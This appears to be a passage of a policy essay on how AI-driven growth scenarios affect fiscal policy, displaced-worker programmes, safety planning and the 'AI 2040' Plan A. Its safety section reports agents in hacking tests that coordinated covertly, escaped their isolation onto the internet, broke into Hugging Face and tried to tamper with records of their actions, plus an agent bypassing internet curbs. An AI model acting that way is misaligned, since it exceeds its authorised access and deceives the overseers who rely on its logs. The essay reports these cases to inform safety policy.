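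The effect on debt also depends on whether the gains go to capital or wages. In the most disruptive scenario of Dynan and colleagues, AI adds one percentage point to TFP growth but displaces 6 percent of workers, and all the gains go to wealthy owners of capital. Debt is then 49 points lower in 2056. It would be 94 points lower if the same gains went to wealthy people's wages as well as their capital, because the government would collect more of them in tax. Dynan and colleagues estimate that it collects about 15 percent of the extra income when all of it comes from capital and 25.9 percent when it comes from both. GDP in this scenario is 35 percent larger after three decades, about the same gain as Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario produces by 2030.

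*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings paper by Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), reaches a similar conclusion, though it covers only ten years. A once-in-a-generation rise in productivity would cut the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP. Five effects of AI could reverse more than half of that improvement: longer lives (and so more spending on pensions), more people on income support, a shift from wages to lightly taxed capital income, higher interest rates, and an arms race that raises defence spending. If AI raises growth only modestly, the gain is far smaller. In *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, Gaudette and Moller (2026) estimate that the deficit would fall by about 0.3 percent of GDP by 2035.

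Applying the tax rates in Dynan and colleagues' paper to the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues gives a rough estimate of what the Treasury would receive. The calculation uses 15 percent on extra capital income and the average federal rate of 20.6 percent on changes in labour income.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra federal revenue, as a share of no-AI GDP | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
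| Share of full compensation for cognitive workers that this covers | All | 77% | 43% | 14% |
| Tax on extra capital income that would cover all of it | 8% | 22% | 36% | 52% |

Even with the fastest growth, today's tax rates don't raise enough revenue to cover full compensation. The economy produces enough money, but most of it stays with the owners of capital unless Congress raises taxes.

### Six policies in the Karger survey

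Karger and colleagues described six policies to their respondents, including how the government would fund each one. Respondents forecast the effect of each policy by itself, ignoring politics, and said whether they would support it. The table gives economists' median forecasts of these effects for 2030, in percentage points. The first forecast in each pair is unconditional, and the second is conditional on rapid AI progress.

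| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Effect on annual growth | Effect on labour force participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +1 |
| Better unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 47.9% | 0 / 0 | −2 / −2 |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI | 34.6% | 44.6% | +0.2 / +0.3 | 0 / 0 |
| Compute tax | 30.5% | 55.2% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
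| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 57.1% | 0 / 0 | +1 / +2 |

The Manhattan Project for AI would spend 0.4 percent of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure. It could help if stalled AI research were the cause of slow growth, but it would do nothing for people who had lost their jobs. The paper's text puts support for the project among economists at 55.8 percent, but a chart seems to assign that figure to AI experts and 34.6 percent to economists.

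Economists don't judge policies only by their effects on economic growth and labour force participation. Most support better unemployment insurance although they expect it to affect neither, and some described it as a way to stabilise society. Similarly, 56.8 percent oppose the job guarantee, although economists expect it to bring the most people into the labour force.

All six policies had poor political prospects. Economists gave the Manhattan Project a 15 percent chance of becoming law by the end of 2026 and, according to Karger and colleagues' summary, gave retraining 10 percent. They gave basic income and the job guarantee less than 1 percent. They made these forecasts when AI had caused little visible harm. Many respondents thought rapid progress would make such laws more likely, and some thought basic income would become inevitable.

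The survey can't show which policies economists would want in a boom, because its questions about support didn't specify a scenario. Several economists wrote that rapid automation might overwhelm programmes designed for a normal economy.

### Retraining and insurance for displaced workers

The survey's retraining policy offers people who lose jobs in high-risk industries up to $25,000 a year for two years, funded by a small payroll tax. Supporting a million trainees would cost up to $25 billion a year, less than 0.1 percent of GDP. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, cognitive occupations lose about 4 million jobs by 2030. Retraining one person for each lost job would cost up to about $200 billion in total, so the government could afford it even if growth were slow.

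It is less certain whether retraining would work. Dynan and colleagues find that government training in the US has a mixed record, with better results from programmes that screen applicants and prepare them for occupations where local employers are hiring. A study of the federal programme for workers displaced by trade found that training and other support raised earnings, but the gain faded within a decade, possibly because technology kept changing. That suggests offering short courses that people can repeat, and slow growth leaves time to organise them.

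In the extreme scenario, employment in cognitive occupations is about 22 percent, or roughly 23 million jobs, lower than it would be without AI. Training that many people at once would be affordable, at about 1.4 percent of the larger GDP, and there would be jobs to train for, because pay in other occupations is a third higher. But a two-year course takes up more than half of the scenario's three and a half years, and colleges couldn't take in 23 million extra students at once. If robots then learned to do manual work, many graduates would have trained for disappearing jobs.

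Wage insurance replaces part of the pay that displaced workers lose when they take a lower-paid job. Under the trade programme, workers aged 50 and over received half the difference in pay for up to two years, so someone who went from $80,000 to $60,000 would get $10,000 a year. Karger and colleagues cite a study which found that the programme shortened unemployment by about four months, raised total earnings by more than $18,000 per worker and paid for itself. Wage insurance suits slow growth well, when few workers are displaced but many of them have to accept lower pay. The programme's legal authority has lapsed, however, and workers who lost their jobs after June 2022 can't claim. A version for AI would also have to decide whether AI caused each job loss, which is much harder to establish than whether imports caused a factory to close.

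Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids that problem because eligibility doesn't depend on which technology caused a layoff. A government could also expand it faster than start a new programme, though the expansion during the Covid pandemic brought errors and fraud. It now pays about half of a person's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks in most states. The version in the survey would pay 75 percent for up to 18 months, but only to workers displaced by automation, so it would bring back the difficulty of proving the cause.

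Each extra percentage point of unemployment adds about 1.7 million unemployed people. If they had earned $60,000 on average, paying them the more generous benefit would cost $77 billion a year, or about a quarter of a percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 8 points higher than without AI, and the cost rises to about 1.5 percent of that scenario's larger GDP. Under the survey's proposal, higher payroll taxes on employers would fund this, which is a poor choice in that scenario. Total pay hardly grows, so the tax rate would have to rise steeply, and each increase would make employees more expensive compared with AI.

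Longer unemployment benefits also weaken the incentive to look for work, though this matters less when jobs are scarce. Neither unemployment insurance nor training for displaced workers would do much for young people who never get a first job, the group slow automation may hurt most.

### A job guarantee

A guaranteed job restores some of what people lose besides income when they are unemployed. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey in which 12,000 Americans imagined a future where robots did most work. Two thirds thought this would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. To replace lost income, 39 percent preferred a public jobs programme and 31 percent a basic income.

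The policy in the Karger survey would offer any adult a federal job at $15 an hour or more with full benefits, funded by a 0.5 percent value-added tax (VAT, a tax on consumer spending). A full-time job at that wage pays about $31,000 a year. The Manhattan Project's funding terms imply that each point of VAT raises about 0.57 percent of GDP, so a 0.5 percent VAT would raise about $86 billion. That would pay the wages of 2.7 million people, with nothing left for benefits, supervision or equipment. Employing the 14 million extra unemployed in the extreme scenario would cost about $430 billion in wages, roughly 1 percent of that scenario's larger GDP.

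A government can create jobs on this scale. The Works Projects Administration of the 1930s employed about 3 million people when the US labour force was about 50 million, the equivalent of about 10 million people today. Construction now needs more skill and machinery than it did then, so Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people instead. Care jobs suit a long decline in office work better than a two-year slump, because care workers are hard to recruit and families depend on them staying.

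Under slow growth with few job losses, the guarantee would probably attract people from low-paid private jobs, and employers would have to raise wages or leave jobs unfilled. Supporters may welcome that, but it has little to do with AI. Under fast growth, an accountant who had earned $90,000 would still lose two thirds of that pay.

### The cost of a basic income

The survey's basic income is $1,000 a month for every adult. The US has about 270 million people aged 16 and over outside the armed forces and institutions, which is close enough to the number of adults for a rough costing:

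270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year

GDP was about $30 trillion in 2025, so the payment would equal 10.8 percent of it. If GDP were a third larger, at $40 trillion, the share would be 8.1 percent. GDP would reach that size in about fourteen and a half years at 2 percent growth, six years at 5 percent and two years at 15 percent.

The survey's designers would fund it with a 15 percent VAT. At the ratio implied by the Manhattan Project's terms, the tax would raise about 8.6 percent of GDP. That falls short by more than 2 percent of GDP today but would leave a small surplus once the economy is a third larger. In the extreme scenario, though, the VAT would raise less than this because most of the extra income goes to people who spend a smaller share of it.

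Less money would be redistributed than the gross cost suggests. An adult who spends $80,000 a year would pay $12,000 in VAT if shops passed on the whole tax, and would break even. People who spend less would gain. Even under this version, the government would have to raise a very large sum and then give most of it back.

As the economy grows, the payment becomes affordable partly because it shrinks relative to other people's incomes. To keep up with average incomes, the payment would have to rise with GDP, and its cost would then stay at 10.8 percent of GDP. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, warn that a payment fixed in dollars would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. They recommend linking it to output or capital income.

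The payment is also poorly targeted when growth is slow. Most of the money would go to people AI hadn't affected, while a displaced office worker would receive a fraction of their old salary. Replacing existing benefits with it would leave the poorest worse off, because those benefits go mainly to children, older people and people with disabilities.

Economists expect basic income to lower labor force participation by 2 percentage points but leave growth unchanged. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because the fall in participation would remove about 3 percent of workers. In ordinary growth accounting, that lowers output by about 2 percent, or 0.4 points a year over five years. Respondents may have assumed that the people who stop working produce little. Trials generally find small effects on work, but most were temporary or paid modest sums, so they are weak evidence about a permanent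 national scheme.

If AI can do nearly every job, this objection is much weaker, because the economy no longer needs everyone to work. Korinek and Megan Juelfs have argued that society should then phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce least and value work least for its own sake. Support would move from benefits tied to employment towards unconditional income. Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose funding a basic income with taxes on consumption. The US has no national VAT, so a government that waited until the jobs had gone would have to create a major new tax during the disruption, which would be much harder than paying everyone the same amount.

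### Taxes on compute, AI services and capital

The survey's compute tax would charge heavy AI users $50 per megawatt-hour of electricity above a threshold and return the money to consumers. It would raise very little. Economists expect AI to use 4 percent of US electricity in 2030, or 7.4 percent if progress is rapid. The country uses roughly 4.2 billion megawatt-hours a year, so even with no threshold the tax would raise $8 billion to $16 billion, or about $30 to $60 per adult. A higher rate would raise more but would also push data centres abroad. The tax makes more sense as a way to slow AI down than as a way to raise money.

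Growiec and colleagues compare taxes using a model in which physical machines, including chips and robots, need instructions from either people or AI software. While people remain essential, AI software's share of income may rise at first but eventually shrinks as software becomes abundant. Once AI can do all essential work, physical machines become the scarce resource and earn nearly all income. A tax on tokens (the units of text that AI models process) could therefore reduce inequality for a while but would lose importance, whereas a tax on income from chips, robots and other capital would keep its base.

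Their conclusion depends on the profits from AI software disappearing, which competition might bring about. Growiec and colleagues note that costly training favours a few large firms and describe such markets as natural monopolies. If those firms kept their prices high, taxing AI services could remain worthwhile. The model also doesn't cover in detail how taxes affect saving and investment, so it can't be used to recommend a tax rate.

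A tax on all capital income could pay for the basic income. Today the tax would need to take an extra 27 percent of capital income, since the basic income would require 10.8 percent of GDP and capital income is 40 percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario, capital income is 81 percent higher and the extra rate falls to about 15 percent. Both figures underestimate the rate needed, because part of capital income only replaces worn-out machines and because investors would respond to the tax.

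That response could hurt workers, because scarce capital holds down wages in Korinek and colleagues' model. Workers could still gain if they received the tax revenue. Taxing unusually high profits does less damage than taxing the ordinary return on a new machine, because an investment that earns such profits would still be worth making after the tax.

If growth is fast, existing taxes are easier to use than new ones. Congress could raise the corporate rate or the top income tax rate without creating a system to value wealth or define an AI company. The main obstacles are political. Capital owners can move assets abroad, and Dynan and colleagues expect these owners' political influence to grow with their share of income. The public seems more willing than economists to tax AI itself, since 55 percent support the compute tax.

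### Public stakes in AI companies

Public ownership gives people a share of profits without a new tax on those profits each year. A government could buy shares through a national investment fund or give every citizen an account. Growiec and colleagues call this universal basic capital and say people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

On paper, putting 30 percent of all capital into equal personal accounts is equivalent to taxing capital income at 30 percent and sharing the revenue equally. Under either policy, the richest tenth of households, who own about 71 percent of wealth, would end up with about 53 percent of capital income (0.7 × 71 + 0.3 × 10).

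A new Congress can cut a tax more easily than it can take away people's shares. Companies also work hard to avoid taxes, but they want to pay their shareholders. Korinek and Lockwood see shares in AI companies as insurance, because the shares pay most if AI does very well.

Such a fund builds up slowly. If the government spent 0.5 percent of GDP a year on shares that returned 6 percent while the economy grew 2 percent, the fund would be worth about 6 percent of GDP after ten years. Paying out 4 percent of it annually would give each adult about $270 in today's economy. Even if AI made the shares five times as valuable, the payment would be only about $1,300, just over one month of the basic income. Buying later costs more, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect profits. Much of the gain may also come before a company sells shares to the public, so the fund might have to back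 start-ups and accept some embarrassing failures.

If a government borrowed to buy shares and AI investment then collapsed, the shares would lose value just as unemployment benefits rose and tax revenue fell, and the government would still owe the money. Dynan and colleagues consider this risk tolerable for a small fund. They also point out that politicians could use the fund to influence companies, and that budget forecasts could overstate the fund's benefits if they counted the expected returns but ignored the risk.

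### Is there a trade-off between money and time?

The cost estimates support only part of the theory that governments have more money but less time to act under fast growth than under slow growth.

Under slow growth, a basic income would be hard to fund, but retraining and better unemployment insurance would probably cost well under 1 percent of GDP. In the modest scenario, the extra revenue exceeds the cost of compensating cognitive workers. Under fast growth, the government has to raise taxes on capital before it can spend most of the gain.

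Slow growth also does not guarantee that governments will use the time it gives them. Dynan and colleagues recall that Chinese imports displaced 1.5 million to 2 million US manufacturing workers between 2000 and 2007, and that much of the policy debate began only after the damage was entrenched. Economic data take time to collect and interpret, and Congress takes even longer to agree on a response.

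Under fast growth, a government can use existing systems to extend unemployment benefits, raise current tax rates and send everyone a payment within months, if the politics allow. It can't create a VAT, a wage-insurance office or a large investment fund that quickly. Starting small versions of these early, possibly with triggers that expand them, would cost little compared with building them in a crisis.

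The mixed scenario is the hardest case because growth is moderate and job losses are heavy. Full compensation would take about half of the extra capital income, compared with just over a third in the extreme scenario.

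## What growth assumptions do to AI safety planning

Governments can track jobs, incomes and output and adjust benefits and taxes in response. Safety policy deals with harms that may not show up first in those figures, such as those from AI systems that help people build weapons or break into computer networks, or that escape human control. Growth still matters to safety planners because it affects how much time, money and political support they have.

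### GDP as a warning signal

Some forecasters judge how fast AI is arriving by whether the world economy will double in four years (growth of about 19 percent a year) before it doubles in one. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, thinks this is a mistake. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and he thinks it could easily come years before growth speeds up.

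Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two depend on different capabilities and would follow them after different delays. AI has to spread through a large part of the economy before it noticeably raises GDP, while a devastating attack or a takeover might need only one system that is good enough at hacking, persuasion or weapons design. Kokotajlo therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects faster growth and the point of no return to arrive together.

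Kokotajlo also points to the European empires. By 1700 they dominated the oceans and directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Better ships and weapons gave them this power long before technology made the world much richer. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy and accepts that growth could speed up first.

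Automated AI research could also barely show up in GDP. Suppose a developer employs 5,000 researchers at $1 million each per year, for a total of $5 billion, or less than 0.02 percent of US GDP. If AI systems inside the company did ten times as much research as those employees, AI progress might speed up greatly while GDP barely moved.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of dangerous AI behavior that did not show up in economic data. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on hacking tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. In July 2026, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. That quarter's growth figure of 4.3 percent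 did not reflect the incident.

GDP can raise false alarms too, because it rises with data-centre construction and falls in a bust, whatever is happening in AI research.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects growth to speed up before the point of no return. Companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so he thinks they could put each generation to wide use in the months or years before a much better one exists. Regulators and the public would then see what AI can do while it was still manageable. Economic use also pays for larger systems, which cost more and which investors won't fund for long without paying customers.

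Kokotajlo partly accepts the point about money. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year, and treats AI companies' revenue growth as evidence of how soon that could happen. Revenue is a much earlier signal than GDP. A company whose sales tripled each year would grow from $30 billion to $270 billion in two years, but $270 billion is still less than 1 percent of US GDP.

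Christiano's reply is stronger if progress requires new data centres than if it comes from better software, because someone has to pay for the data centres. With better software, a company could improve its AI systems on chips it already owns, and, as Chan and colleagues point out, companies use these systems internally first, where outsiders can't see them.

### What safety policy can do at different growth rates

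The time evaluators and lawmakers have to act depends on how fast AI capabilities improve. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all AI research and no other bottleneck appeared, progress could be ten times faster within about a year and a half. At that pace, a three-month safety evaluation would span as much progress as now takes two and a half years, even if the economy were growing at 2 percent. Fast growth from wider use of existing systems would strain job centres and tax offices, but it would leave safety evaluators about as much time as before.

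The pace of growth affects whether governments want to restrain AI. When growth is slow, much of it may come from AI investment, so limiting AI could cause a downturn within months if it frightened investors. When growth is fast, governments come to depend on AI for revenue. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the extra federal revenue by 2030 equals roughly 5 percent of what GDP would have been without AI. If the government spent it on supporting workers who lost their jobs to AI, strict limits on AI would leave those workers worse off.

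Faster revenue growth increases the sales a developer could lose by delaying a model for safety testing. If revenue triples each year and a test holds back the next model by a month, revenue could be about 9 percent lower in every later month than without the delay (3^(1/12) ≈ 1.096). If revenue grows by 20 percent a year, the loss is about 1.5 percent. Even with slower growth, a company that borrowed heavily for data centres may rush out a model to reassure its lenders.

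High unemployment could give politicians a reason to limit AI, but limits designed to save jobs may do little for safety. A ban on AI in customer service would protect call-centre staff but still let AI developers automate their own research. Safety advocates may still benefit from public anger over unemployment if they have proposals ready that address both problems.

After an investment bust, developers would probably protect the teams that bring in revenue, which safety teams seldom do. Government evaluators could lose funding as tax receipts fell. Capabilities might improve more slowly, giving the remaining safety researchers more time. Cheap computing power would help academics who study AI safety, but it would also help careless developers.

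### What a one-year delay costs

The economic cost of pacing depends on how much growth AI would otherwise have added. Suppose the economy grows 2 percent a year without AI and at a faster rate *g* with it, and a government postpones AI's contribution by exactly one year. After that year, the economy grows at *g*, but GDP is always lower than it would have been by a share

1 − 1.02/(1 + *g*)

| Growth with AI | GDP lost in each later year | Total lost over ten years, in years of today's GDP | GDP lost in each later year if the delay stops all growth |
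|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 0.4 | 4.8% |
| 15% | 11.3% | 2.6 | 13.0% |

With US GDP at about $30 trillion and growth of 2 percent without AI, postponing AI would reduce output in the first year by $0.9 trillion if growth with AI would be 5 percent, and by $3.9 trillion if it would be 15 percent. If growth would be 2 percent even with AI, postponing it would not reduce output.

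These estimates overstate the losses from a pause that only stops companies from training more capable models, because people could keep finding uses for existing models. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved again, it would transform the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. But GDP leaves out some of the harm from a delay. If AI were going to help cure a disease, a year's delay would mean another year of deaths from it.

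A planner can compare the loss with the risk that the delay removes. Suppose AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that ends all future output, and the planner cares only about expected output. At 5 percent growth, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to about 12.5 percent or lower. At 15 percent growth, it has to cut the risk to about 4 percent.

This test is biased against delay. It assumes that growth stays at 15 percent forever, so the delayed economy never catches up. If the boom lasts ten years whenever it starts, the delayed economy reaches the same level a year later, and the total cost is 2.6 years of today's GDP. Most people also care more about staying alive than about becoming several times richer. But the test shows why the growth forecast matters. It also shows why a delay has to improve safety to be worth its cost, since a year's delay costs the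 same whether or not anyone does useful safety work.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for pacing AI development is Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. The project expects that without decisive action by the US and Chinese governments, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would arrive in 2030. Under Plan A, it arrives in 2040.

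The US and China first take joint control of the supply of advanced chips, find nearly all existing ones and move them into data centres that both can inspect. They ban the rapid feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and require developers to publish their research methods so that safety problems are visible and other companies can catch up. Each country can also destroy the other's newer data centres if the deal collapses, so neither could use the extra chips to race ahead. In the mid-2030s, both pause development once AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on making more powerful systems safe.

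The economy in this "slowdown" grows far faster than any in history. GDP grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone receives a dividend, tied to computing power, that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote parts of the scenario.

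To keep this growth under control, the countries confine AI-run industry to special zones and let production of robots and chips grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the US cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The cap exists partly for military reasons. If the US economy grew 150 percent a year and China's grew 100 percent, the ratio of the US economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. If they grew 3 and 2 percent a year, the ratio would increase by only about 10 percent.

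A cap of fourfold growth a year is generous, since it lets output double every six months. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the doubling time at 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for mature designs, if robot makers match the most comparable past cases. The cap would therefore restrain robot makers only if they were already expanding at close to the fastest rates Epoch AI considers. Epoch AI's figures also imply that humanoid output is now about 17,000 a year, which would reach about 70 million a year if it quadrupled every year for six years.

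Astral Codex Ten argues against going slower because the deal would probably fall apart if it had to last many decades. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, and even the US–Russian START treaties, which held for decades, have now expired. A country could hide about 1.5 percent of its chips and, after a decade or more, build dangerous AI with them. Better chips and algorithms would also make cheating easier every year. A long delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

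Fast growth also makes Plan A politically attractive, because it creates enough wealth to compensate nearly everyone. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the whole argument is wrong if AI is heading only for a few useful innovations in the 2040s. But Kokotajlo's own view of GDP implies that danger could come before growth, in which case leaders would have to sign the agreement before they had any of the wealth that is supposed to make it acceptable.

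### Could the US and China agree to it?

The AI Futures Project itself doubts that Plan A will happen. 80,000 Hours reports a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like it does. Even then, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent, which he considers better than the alternatives. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the individual odds as 3 to 15 percent and cites the project's own estimate of a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

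Friedman argues that a shared fear of AI doesn't produce a bargain that both the United States and China would accept. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, so Washington would refuse it. Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment. Inspectors can detect violations, but they can't give either government a reason to stay in the agreement as the balance of power shifts. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines and shared tests for specific catastrophic capabilities.

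A robot cap would be especially hard to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while a limit based on existing numbers would preserve it. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. At one point in the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree. Governments would be reluctant to let a rival destroy their data centres without such a procedure. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might never agree on whether an AI project had become dangerous. China may also see no need for a deal, since it trails the US by only about eight months in AI models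 and leads in robots, batteries and electricity.

One reply in defense of Plan A was that even a loose agreement would be better than the current race, and that the US would have more reason to want one if China caught up. This answers only part of the objection, because whichever country was ahead would still have little reason to sign.

Other critics think Plan A is too permissive. In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wants restrictions on publishing AI research, and another would limit the supply of computing power instead of trying to suppress better algorithms. The second reader thinks this approach might gain 15 to 30 years. But it would also give up much of the growth that pays for Plan A's dividend.

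### Preparing to pace automated research

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues call for preparations that don't depend on a grand bargain. The group includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Korinek. They say AI could take over most AI research within a few years, and that this might trigger an "intelligence explosion" in which years of progress take months or less.

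An explosion in AI progress would require a growing workforce of AI researchers to outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements. This happens if the returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, based on limited data. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent an explosion, though the evidence on that is mixed.

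They want governments to require AI companies to report:

- how much of their research AI does, and how fast their algorithms are improving;
- how they divide spending between human researchers, experiments and running AI researchers;
- how they supervise AI systems used in research, and any incidents involving them.

These warnings would come much earlier than any from GDP. Governments should also prepare ways to slow automated research if the evidence becomes worrying. They could make further development conditional on adequate safeguards, limit how much capabilities can increase in a given period, and work with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular research projects. They would also need tools to verify agreements with other countries.

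Building these tools would barely reduce growth, so it makes sense whether growth turns out slow or fast. Growth would fall substantially only if a government used them. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

### Does pursuing growth make AI more dangerous?

Post-growth economists think rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal and aim instead for wellbeing, equality and a healthy environment. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that competition for profit rewards speed over safety, and that an AI system trained to pursue endless growth might pursue it at humanity's expense. They also expect efficiency gains from AI to increase consumption, and so environmental damage.

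Their alternative is satisficing, which means meeting several basic goals at once without pushing any to an extreme. They would cap the energy or computing power that AI uses, turn leading AI developers into not-for-profit bodies and favour AI tools over agents that act on their own.

The argument about competition is more convincing than the one about training, because it matches the pressure on companies to release models early. Developers don't train their systems to maximise GDP, and a system with some other badly chosen goal could be just as dangerous in an economy that had given up on growth. Military rivalry would also continue, so a country that slowed down alone might fall behind. O'Neill and colleagues propose governing AI as a global commons, which would need much the same international agreement as Plan A.

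Preferring AI tools lowers growth by a median of 2.6 percentage points a year in Sytsma's simulations. O'Neill and colleagues would consider much of that a minor loss in rich countries, because extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met.

Astral Codex Ten supports Plan A but takes nearly the opposite view of growth. It argues that blocking technology has historically been one of the worst possible bets, causing preventable poverty and death in small doses and trapping societies in "pessimism, paranoia, and zero-sum thinking" in large ones. Post-growth writers direct their criticism at wealthy countries, but a slowdown there would also affect the poorer countries that sell to them.

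Slower growth also makes it harder to share income peacefully. If a government moves 1 percent of GDP to displaced workers while the economy grows 5 percent, everyone else can still gain about 4 percent of GDP. At 2 percent growth they gain about 1 percent, and with no growth they lose 1 percent. But fast growth doesn't guarantee peace. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital, and people who see others getting much richer may be angrier than people in an economy where nobody's income is rising.

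### The pauses of 2026

AI companies restrained themselves in 2026, but briefly and after things had gone wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking capability, with limits on who could use its full abilities.

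On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around the internet restrictions on a training run. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then promised to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

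Competition affects how willing AI companies are to slow development for safety. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to coordinate on a slower pace of development. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

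The US government declined to impose one. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026), and he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Economic growth is one possible motive for his position, and rivalry with China is another.

The pauses had no visible effect on US growth, which was strong that quarter. Customers could keep using existing models, and builders could keep working on data centres. This is little evidence of how a year-long pause across the industry would affect growth, since investors might then doubt that the data centres were worth finishing. Investors seem to have tolerated OpenAI's restraint so far. The day after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation,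 Bloomberg News reports* (2026) described plans to raise money at a valuation well above March's $852 billion, though the talks may have begun before the delay.

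## Choosing policies without knowing the growth rate

Governments have to choose policies before they know whether the economy will boom or grow at an ordinary rate. A universal payment that would make sense in a boom would waste money in an ordinary decade, while programmes sized for an ordinary decade would be too small in a boom. Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, argues that policymakers can act without knowing the scale or pace of AI displacement. That is true if some policy does acceptably well in every scenario. Planners call such a policy robust, and to find one they need a way to compare policies whose results depend on an unknown growth rate.

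### Four ways to decide

Suppose a government can do nothing new, start a permanent universal payment now, or pass a law now for a transfer that begins only if a trigger is met. A trigger is a measurable condition set in advance, such as an unemployment rate of 8 percent. The table gives invented losses for each choice, as a percentage of one year's GDP. Each loss combines the harm the policy fails to prevent with the money it wastes.

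| Policy | Slow growth | Moderate growth | Fast growth | Expected loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0 | 2 | 9 | 2.20 | 7 |
| Standing universal payment | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Transfer on a trigger | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.09 | 1 |
| The same transfer, started late | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 1.79 | 6 |

The expected losses use weights of 39 percent for slow growth, 47 for moderate and 14 for fast. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study gave these probabilities to three levels of AI capability, not to growth rates, so the weights only illustrate the method.

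A planner who prepares for the most likely case looks only at the moderate column and chooses the transfer on a trigger. If no trigger were available, the same planner would do nothing new, because that loses 2 rather than 3 under moderate growth. The loss would be 9 if growth turned out fast. This method is easy to explain, but it ignores every scenario except one, which in this example has less than an even chance of happening.

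Minimising expected loss weights the loss in each scenario by its probability. With no new policy, the expected loss is 0.39 × 0 + 0.47 × 2 + 0.14 × 9 = 2.20. The standing payment has a higher expected loss because it is expensive in the two scenarios that together have an 86 percent chance. The transfer on a trigger has the lowest expected loss.

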